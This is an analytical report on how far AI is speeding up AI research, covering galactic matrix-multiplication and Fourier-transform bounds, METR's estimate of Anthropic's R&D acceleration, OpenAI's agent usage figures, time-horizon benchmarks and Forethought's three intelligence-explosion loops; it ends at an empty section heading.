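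So far there is no real saving, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it came from. But the sum has an empty stretch between its two ends. OpenAI's construction, which Pass generalised, uses the empty stretch to carry part of one more product, so c multiplications now give c + 2 outputs. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain, and further steps turn it into a rule for multiplying matrices in blocks, like Strassen's. For a given c, the method can reach any exponent above

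(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 2 this comes to 3, no better than the textbook value. With c = 10 it is 2.367, which is below the old record, and with c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, it approaches 9/4, or 2.25.

Two other groups also re-proved the bound. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it to every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations, and showed that the ingredients of the proof cannot give a bound better than 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proved the same bound over every field without some of the more advanced mathematics in OpenAI's proof.

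On November 24, OpenAI proved that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. It starts from a network that sorts a list and looks for repeated items. If the exponent were lower, many of these networks could be repeatedly compressed into one until the result was too small to do the job. OpenAI checked the exponent with Lean, software that verifies proofs line by line. The result also rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun gave in a September preprint.

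### Hidden constants

Pass calls his new algorithm "galactic", the usual term for methods that are worth using only at sizes nobody will ever need. For matrices with 10,000 rows, it would need about a thousandth of the textbook method's multiplications if the constant multipliers were all 1, but they are far from 1.

The size comes from the number of intermediate products, which is c raised to the number of variables. Getting close to 9/4 requires a large c. With c = 100 and ten variables, a single step of the method already involves 10²⁰ products.

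A large constant factor can outweigh a lower exponent at practical matrix sizes. Suppose a method multiplies two n × n matrices in K × n^2.25 operations, where K is a constant, while the textbook method takes n³. The new method uses fewer operations only when n^0.75 is larger than K. If K were a million, n would have to exceed 100 million, and storing one such matrix at a byte per entry would take 10,000 terabytes. The matrices in today's language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

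This problem is old. *Fast Feasible and Unfeasible Matrix Multiplication* (Pan, 2018) found that every method then known with an exponent below 2.7733 beat the textbook method only on matrices far too large for any foreseeable use. By that standard, even the record exponent of 2.371 was irrelevant to computing practice, and lowering it to 2.25 does not change that.

The proof that 9/4 is the limit means that no researcher, however intelligent, can further improve the exponent of exact multiplication. AI developers can still reduce the constants, do fewer multiplications or accept approximate answers, which are the methods they mostly use already.

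### The faster Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The standard method since 1965 requires on the order of n log n operations for n samples. A preprint that OpenAI dated September 25, 2026 reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to very slightly below 1.

*A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) is the latest of several refinements to this line of work, and OpenAI's Codex contributed throughout. Its version takes on the order of n(log n)^0.99698 operations. For a signal with a billion samples, that saves about 0.9%, ignoring constants. The constants are enormous here too. The construction combines a basic unit with itself 11,640 times, and each computation it handles then involves at least 21^11,640 coordinates, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

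Yao and Liu's own refinement lowered the power of the logarithm by about 6 billionths, and they calculated that the underlying circuit allowed almost no further improvement. OpenAI's November paper then used a different construction to bring the power down almost to one half. It also proved that the power cannot go below one half in the standard model, where a circuit only adds and scales values. At a billion samples, a power of one half would mean four or five times fewer operations, again ignoring constant factors.

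Reducing the constant helps at ordinary sizes. *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms From Matrix Non-Rigidity* (Alman and Rao, 2022) lowered the count to 3.75n log n, compared with 5n log n for the 1965 method, without changing the power. That is 25% fewer operations at any large size, far more than Yao and Liu's version would save on a signal of a billion samples.

Even a Fourier transform algorithm that uses fewer operations may not make an AI system faster. AI chips have special circuits for matrix multiplication that are much faster than their general-purpose ones. Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, describes a way to run Fourier transforms as a series of matrix multiplications to use these circuits. When Fourier transforms are run this way, the number of operations is a poor guide to the running time. Ordinary transformers also have little use for Fourier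 transforms.

### Fast multiplication in real AI systems

Neither of the autumn results speeds up AI in practice. According to thezvi, nobody had yet found a case where the new matrix method was faster. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* says the finding will not make ChatGPT or other AI tools suddenly faster.

Simpler methods do make language models faster. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) presents software that chooses among Strassen's method, AlphaTensor's and others, or uses the textbook method when that is quicker. On language-model workloads, it outperformed the standard libraries by 8 to 18%. On three models, including DeepSeek-R1, it sped up the stage in which a model reads its prompt by an average of 11 to 18%. Only part of the speedup comes from AI-designed algorithms, since the software can also choose Strassen's method,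 which a person designed, and much of the gain depends on careful engineering.

That engineering is necessary because one level of Strassen's method removes only an eighth of the multiplications, and it creates intermediate matrices that the chip has to write to memory and read back. The extra traffic can take more time than the method saves on multiplication. The benefit also depends on the shape of the matrices. When a model writes its answer one token at a time, the matrices are usually thin and the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so reducing the number of multiplications saves less time.

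Accuracy is another obstacle. AI developers increasingly store numbers in 8 bits, which makes computing cheaper but rounds every number heavily. Strassen's method adds and subtracts blocks before multiplying them, and the resulting sums and differences are then rounded. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* that, under their model of rounding, every seven-multiplication method for 2-by-2 blocks has at least 5/3 the typical error of the textbook method. Strassen's original version has twice the textbook method's error. Each further level multiplies the error again, so two levels give at least 2.8 times the error while removing just under a quarter of the multiplications.

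Their best version removed 10 to 55% of the harm that Strassen's original algorithm did to the predictions of two models with about 70 billion parameters. A developer using it would still trade some quality for speed.

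## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR's best estimate is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the difference. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and still would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has published a good deal about how its researchers use AI, but no estimate of how much this speeds up its research.

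### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) between August 12 and October 29. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

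The headline estimate puts the pace in October 2026 at about twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on this figure, but some disagreed.

Much of the public evidence is a single graph of Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

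The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. The method also assumes a particular distribution of task difficulty, and other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimated speed-up has risen as Anthropic has trained more models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 after including newer internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these,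 which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October.

### A faster trend or a single jump?

Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, which can look like acceleration. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year and the larger run added another 7. The index would rise 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, even if research had not sped up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Toby Ord raised this objection and, after allowing for the jump, read the graph as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast.

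If Mythos had been only a jump, the models after it should have returned to the old slope, and the unreleased ones did not. But there could have been both a jump and a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph with several trend lines and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. The published scores are good evidence of some acceleration, but weaker evidence that it is as large as twofold.

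The estimate also fell, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. However, Karthik Tadepalli, whose pooled efficiency estimate appeared earlier, checked METR's result against public data. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it.

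The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark graph was just the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously.

### Why METR thinks AI is the cause

METR finds a large acceleration surprising, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on compute. Doubling the pace should therefore take a big increase in some input to research. METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration, because the growth of Anthropic's training compute has not sped up.

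The remaining possible causes of the faster pace are people, data, new research ideas and AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks they cannot explain why the faster pace has lasted. AI help fits the timing better, because the acceleration began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and Anthropic has used AI more and more since then.

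According to the interviews, researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Now, one said, people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Most of the gain comes from this kind of assistance. AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff described early signs of such work in several areas.

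METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then on the simplest reading AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate (the original 1 plus 80% of the added 1). The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff do not agree on the share.

The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's faster progress may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from AI help with research. The best scores across the industry also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no sign of it, so each company has doubled its pace once, at different times. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, and Anthropic's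 may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

This is a serious challenge to the 80% figure. It also weakens METR's argument from persistence, because OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate long after the change in training method. The evidence that could decide between the two explanations, such as Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and algorithmic progress, is mostly secret. The interviews and the heavy use of agents are strong evidence that AI contributes something, but they don't show that it contributes as much as 80%.

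METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It found no significant bottleneck. Its view changed several times as it received more detail, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

METR lists reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It could be too high if Anthropic's growth before late 2025 was unusually slow, or if gains on checkable tasks do not carry over to other work. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index can fail to reflect real progress. For instance, scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

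### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a finding depended on removed evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement more than METR considers ideal.

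Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable if the details are as useful as he implies, but it also means the public is less likely to see stronger evidence of a speed-up.

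An example from August shows why outside access matters. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but METR judged that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

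METR's independence had some limits. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### AI agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures show how much its researchers use AI, which is easier to measure than how much AI speeds up their progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time was below human working time.

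An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. The count includes agents that other agents start, and six hours spent on a dead end add as much to it as six hours spent solving the problem. The figure is therefore a poor measure of output, but it does show how widespread agents have become. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

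Researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute grew a lot over the same period, so some of the increase may come from having more chips.

Agents have taken over some of the work that used to interrupt people. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped offering the sessions. Agents still did very little high-level planning, and people chose which ideas to pursue.

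OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time. This is consistent with the need for human intervention, because an intern works under direction.

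By August, AI was completing 26% of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision. If this AI work took people no time, staff would do the other 74%, and the company would get 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work from the same people. To double the amount of work, AI would also have to speed up the 74% that staff do, which fits METR's finding that assistance matters more than autonomous work.

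### Why personal speed-ups overstate the total

Anthropic employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with emoji reactions, and they reported their own speed rather than the company's.

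Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day writing code and four on everything else, such as choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI cuts the coding time to zero, a day's work takes four hours, and the researcher can do two days' work in one. The other four hours limit the speedup, just as the rest of the training run limited the gain from AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

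If coding takes a fraction f of research time and AI makes coding s times as fast, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/s).

| Speed-up in coding | Total gain if coding takes half the time | Total gain if coding takes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 8× | 1.8× | 3.3× |
| Coding is free | 2× | 5× |

For someone's whole job to go 12 times as fast, AI would have to remove at least eleven twelfths of the time it takes. Some of those polled may have estimated the speedup only for the tasks they give to Claude, leaving out the rest of their work.

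Even a true 12-fold gain for every employee would not make the company's models improve 12 times as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait days for chips. The additional experiments are also likely to be less useful, because a researcher who could test only one idea would have picked the most promising.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate the speedup from data more solid than a poll. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled, because even instant coding would only have doubled the time left for other work. The eightfold rise suggests that researchers now use much more code for each result.

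How much extra code increases research output depends on how well code can replace other work. In one standard model, output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that a researcher's output more than doubled in every model he considered.

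Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is as useful today as it was before 2025 and that code is no wordier, but AI-written code may be both less useful per line and wordier. A commenter on Kwa's post described another way the gain could disappear. Their team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Even if Kwa is right, his lower bound does not imply that Anthropic has reached METR's headline figure. AI progress depends on compute as well as labour, so doubling research output per person would normally produce less than twice the progress. Either the gain in output per person at Anthropic is well above twofold, or compute limits research less than most people think, or METR's estimate is too high.

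### The developer trials

The best way to find out whether AI makes people faster is a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports one run by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

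The 19% slowdown is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since then. Their misjudgement is more relevant today, because people who thought AI made them faster when it had slowed them down give us a good reason to distrust the 12-fold figure. In May 2026, METR made a similar criticism of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and framing, and partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

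METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers from a wider range of projects, including 10 from the first trial. As in the first trial, developers described each task before METR randomly allowed or banned AI for it, then recorded how long the task took. METR explained in February 2026 that the experiment no longer worked well because AI use had become so common.

Developers in the trial choose which tasks to submit, so they can leave out tasks they don't want to do without AI. The trial then loses the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Developers can also start an agent on one task and work on something else while it runs, so the time spent on a single task no longer measures how much they get done. METR has been looking for other methods.

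### Time horizons

A model's time horizon measures what the model can do, so it doesn't rely on people's estimates of how much the model helps them. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people take. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the model succeeding half the time.

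METR's original tasks varied widely in length. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes 66 short steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. This range allowed METR to put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one graph.

A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours, and will fail at half of such tasks. The horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% figure was imprecise, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours.

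According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

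A model with a 27-hour horizon can do some jobs that would take a skilled person more than three working days. A company couldn't necessarily give it three days of any researcher's work, though, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and usually an automatic way to check the answer, and research often has neither.

### Benchmarks and real research

The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, in which agents complete far shorter tasks than METR's graph suggests. Between June and October, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly than METR's trend would have predicted. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need answers that a program can grade, so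 they leave out the messy tasks that fill much of a real working day.

This criticism also applies to METR's Anthropic estimate, because the capability index is built from gradable tests. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that progress on all research tasks has doubled.

But part of the gap may come from how people use agents. OpenAI reports that researchers give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve. Suppose an agent gets better at every kind of four-hour task, but researchers start giving it the kinds they used to do themselves. Its success rate on four-hour tasks could stay the same, and the measured horizon would hardly move. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem, which is its main advantage over data from real use.

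The two measures also determine task length differently. A company's classifier estimates how long a task would have taken a person, while METR times people doing the tasks. Someone who already knows the code may need an hour for a job that takes a newcomer a day, so a "four-hour task" can mean quite different things in the two datasets.

An agent doesn't have to work alone to be useful. If a researcher spends half an hour correcting an agent and another half hour checking its work on a task that would have taken the researcher six hours, the agent still saves five hours. So AI could be speeding up research a lot now even if researchers often have to intervene. The need to intervene is a bigger obstacle to full automation, where nobody is left to do it, and on that question Naam's evidence matters more than the benchmarks.

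Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR has measured the acceleration at one company, but the most detailed public record of agents' everyday work comes from another. If Anthropic published its agents' success rates by task length, outsiders could check whether its research had sped up while its agents' tasks stayed short.

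## Why is the software loop expected before AI-driven chip design and chip production?

Software research happens on computers, and a new AI model can start helping to build its successor within months. A new chip takes a year or more to reach data centres, and a new chip factory takes years to build. These delays are the best reason to expect the software loop to start first. But it may still be too weak to keep accelerating, and the researchers who proposed this order think it is the least likely of the three loops to accelerate by itself.

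### Three loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. It could write better software, design better chips or, together with robots, build more chips. The table gives the paper's rough odds that each loop would accelerate by itself once AI does all the work in it.

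| Loop | Work AI has to take over | Delay in each round | Odds of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model, less for fine-tuning | 50% |
| Chip technology | All research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% |
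| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials | Years to build a factory | 80% |

Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their circuits.

The slower loops, chip technology and chip production, are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. This is fairly easy to imagine for chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots' design raises output further. For chip technology, Forethought cites historical data in which each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. It expects fewer doublings from increasing thinking alone, since hardware research also needs equipment,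 but probably still more than one. Some estimates for software are above one doubling and others are below.

These odds are judgements, not a model's output. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the companion paper behind them, gives only qualitative explanations and relies on mathematical work that was unpublished at the time. The odds also leave out regulation and conflict, which could slow any of the loops.

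Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose doubling research effort raises software efficiency by 0.8 of a doubling, which is too little for acceleration. If the same enlarged AI workforce also improves chips by 0.4 of a doubling, effective compute grows by 1.2 doublings, and progress accelerates. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at 90% when chip production is included.

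### Testing the reasons for the order

An AI agent can do AI research without a body, because the work consists of reading, writing code, running experiments in a data centre and studying the results. Chip production needs miners, builders and technicians, so AI can't take it over without capable robots. But the need for physical work hardly explains why software would come before chip design, because Nvidia's engineers also work on computers. The argument applies better to the laboratories of TSMC and ASML, where researchers have to make things to test their ideas.

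Forethought also argues that automatic feedback is harder to get for hardware, because experiments happen in the physical world. This is true of new ways of printing circuits, but much less so of circuit designs, which a simulator can check before anyone makes them. In tests that OpenAI described in November 2026, its models redesigned two small open-source processors, while ordinary software checked the processors' outputs and estimated their speed. Some software research, such as the search for better training methods, is also hard to check.

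Another reason is that AI companies own the workflow they want to automate, so they can record how their researchers work and train models on the data. Much of the skill in chipmaking, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Part of this argument has become outdated since March 2025. OpenAI now designs chips with Broadcom and is training a model called GPT-Synopsys to use Synopsys's chip-design tools as an expert would. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have their own AI chips, and that Anthropic wants to build one. AI companies are therefore collecting the design data they used to lack, but not the know-how inside TSMC's factories or ASML's laboratories.

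The argument that has held up best is that software research has shorter delays than chip design or production. A company that wants faster progress will put its AI researchers where results come back soonest. Ord calls the length of one cycle of a feedback loop a neglected parameter with a pivotal role in any intelligence explosion. Suppose software research makes AI researchers 20% more productive every three months, while chip design makes them twice as productive every two years. After two years, eight rounds of software improvement will have multiplied their productivity by 1.2^8, or about 4.3, while one round of chip improvement will have only doubled it.

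Software would come first even if AI learned to do software research and chip work on the same day, because AI systems could train several new models while factories were still making the first new chips.

### AI in chip design

In a loose sense the chip loop is older than the software one, because better computers have long powered better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues point out. More recently, AI has begun to do some of the designing. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip arranges the components of a chip in hours, which takes human teams months or longer. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Google used it on four generations of TPUs, its own AI chips.

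Language models now help design the circuits as well. In early 2025, OpenAI began using its models on Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. It estimates that the models' suggestions shrank the basic logic cells by about 13% in one of the chip's arithmetic units and 10% in another. OpenAI then worked with AMD, using its models to improve parts of an upcoming graphics chip by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

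These gains are small, though impressive given that experts had already worked hard on the production designs. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that they apply to individual circuit blocks, not whole chips. Even if AMD's entire chip delivered 14% more computing, the gain would equal only about seven weeks of software progress at Tadepalli's pooled rate of 2.5-fold a year.

AI agents can also design a simple processor from scratch. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor, and it produced a complete layout in 12 hours. They estimated that the processor would perform roughly as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Some people in the industry objected that the underlying models may have seen open-source processors of this type in training, which would make the task easier. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports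 that objection and describes a newer version of the agent, which took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

In OpenAI's own tests on two open-source processors, its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing design, but starting from scratch let them leave out features that the test workloads barely used. OpenAI says a more realistic test would require those features, limit the chip's area more tightly and check timing after physical layout.

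AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 to build what the company calls a recursive loop, in which AI designs chips and the chips train better AI (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). The company first raised $35 million and has since raised another $300 million, and Nvidia is among its investors. Goldie talks about designing a chip in a week, Infobae reports. The most advanced chips usually take 18 to 36 months, according to *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, published by Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company.

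### The wait after the design

Even if AI could design a chip in a week, a full cycle of the chip loop would take longer, because much of the delay comes after the design is finished, as it did with Jalapeño.

OpenAI (2026) says that its models helped take its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from the first hiring for the team in mid-2024 and get about 16 months, which puts tape-out in late 2025. Samples were running in OpenAI's laboratory by June 2026. When OpenAI published *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) in August, it was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start deploying it by the end of the year. Axios reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027.

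The chip took nine months to design and about 14 more to manufacture, test and prepare. If AI had cut the design time to zero, the chip would have arrived after 14 months instead of 23, or about 1.6 times as fast. An experienced chip company might move faster after tape-out, and AI can help with that stage too. But 14 months is more than four times as long as a typical training run.

The same project also shows how much faster software improvements can produce gains. For selected parts of one language model, AI wrote code for Jalapeño that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. This gain was much larger than the 10 to 13% savings in circuit area, and it required no new chips. As with the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved, the gain for the whole model would be smaller.

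Jalapeño also can't close the chip loop by itself, because OpenAI did not design it for training. It does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with, so it could run more AI researchers on the same electricity. But OpenAI still needs chips from Nvidia and other suppliers to train those AI researchers' successors.

### Robots and scarce chips

Chip production is the furthest from automation. Forethought's version of the loop needs robots that can mine and transport raw materials, then build and run factories. In March 2025, Forethought called robotics a relatively slow area of AI. Robots have improved since then, but people still build the factories and the machines inside them.

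The factories are also struggling to meet demand. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity for its most advanced chips and for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Waiting times for chipmaking equipment, previously three to six months, have reportedly grown to as long as eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also reportedly need three to four times as much testing time as the previous generation, and the next generation, Rubin, may need up to seven times as much.

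Packaging capacity is nevertheless growing fast. Industry estimates in the same article put TSMC's at more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which many chips are made at once. But new sources of supply take time. In October, GlobalFoundries agreed to make one component of TSMC's packages in the United States, but it doesn't expect to ramp up production until the first half of 2028.

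A shortage of chips strengthens the incentive to start with software, because a company that can't buy more chips can still get more out of the ones it has. The effect on chip design is less clear. Better designs do make better use of scarce wafers and data centres, as Goldie argues, but a new chip still has to compete for space in the same factories. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* reports that Google used to release a new AI processor every two years and released two at once in 2026, but it too faces shortages.

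### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI would spread through ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research, and that most of its economic value would come from those jobs.

Part of their argument is that there is far more to gain from automating ordinary work than from automating research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of this to public and private research and development. Most of the rest came from capital investment and from things like better management and learning on the job. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

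They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others required abilities such as handling equipment, working with other people or keeping a complex project on course. They argue that an AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs.

The figures on value are weak evidence about the order of the loops because they cover research across the whole economy, where other companies often get most of the benefit of a discovery. An AI company that finds a better training method can keep much of the benefit, at least for a while. It can also sell a model to accountants while using the same model for research. AI research involves no tissue samples or toxic chemicals, so medical science is a poor guide to how hard AI research is to automate. AI already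 does a good part of the research at Anthropic with only high-level supervision.

Erdil and Barnett have a stronger case about full automation. The last parts of an AI researcher's job to be automated may be choosing a direction and managing a project for months, and an AI that could do those things could probably replace most people who work at a computer. The software loop might then reach full strength after AI had already changed the economy a great deal. It could still do so before AI-driven chip production, which needs physical work that most office jobs don't.

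Erdil and Barnett also doubt that software research can get far without more compute for experiments. If they are right, rapid progress will need a steady supply of new chips. AI could speed up chip production, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably in many of the industries that supply chipmakers.

### The loop through money

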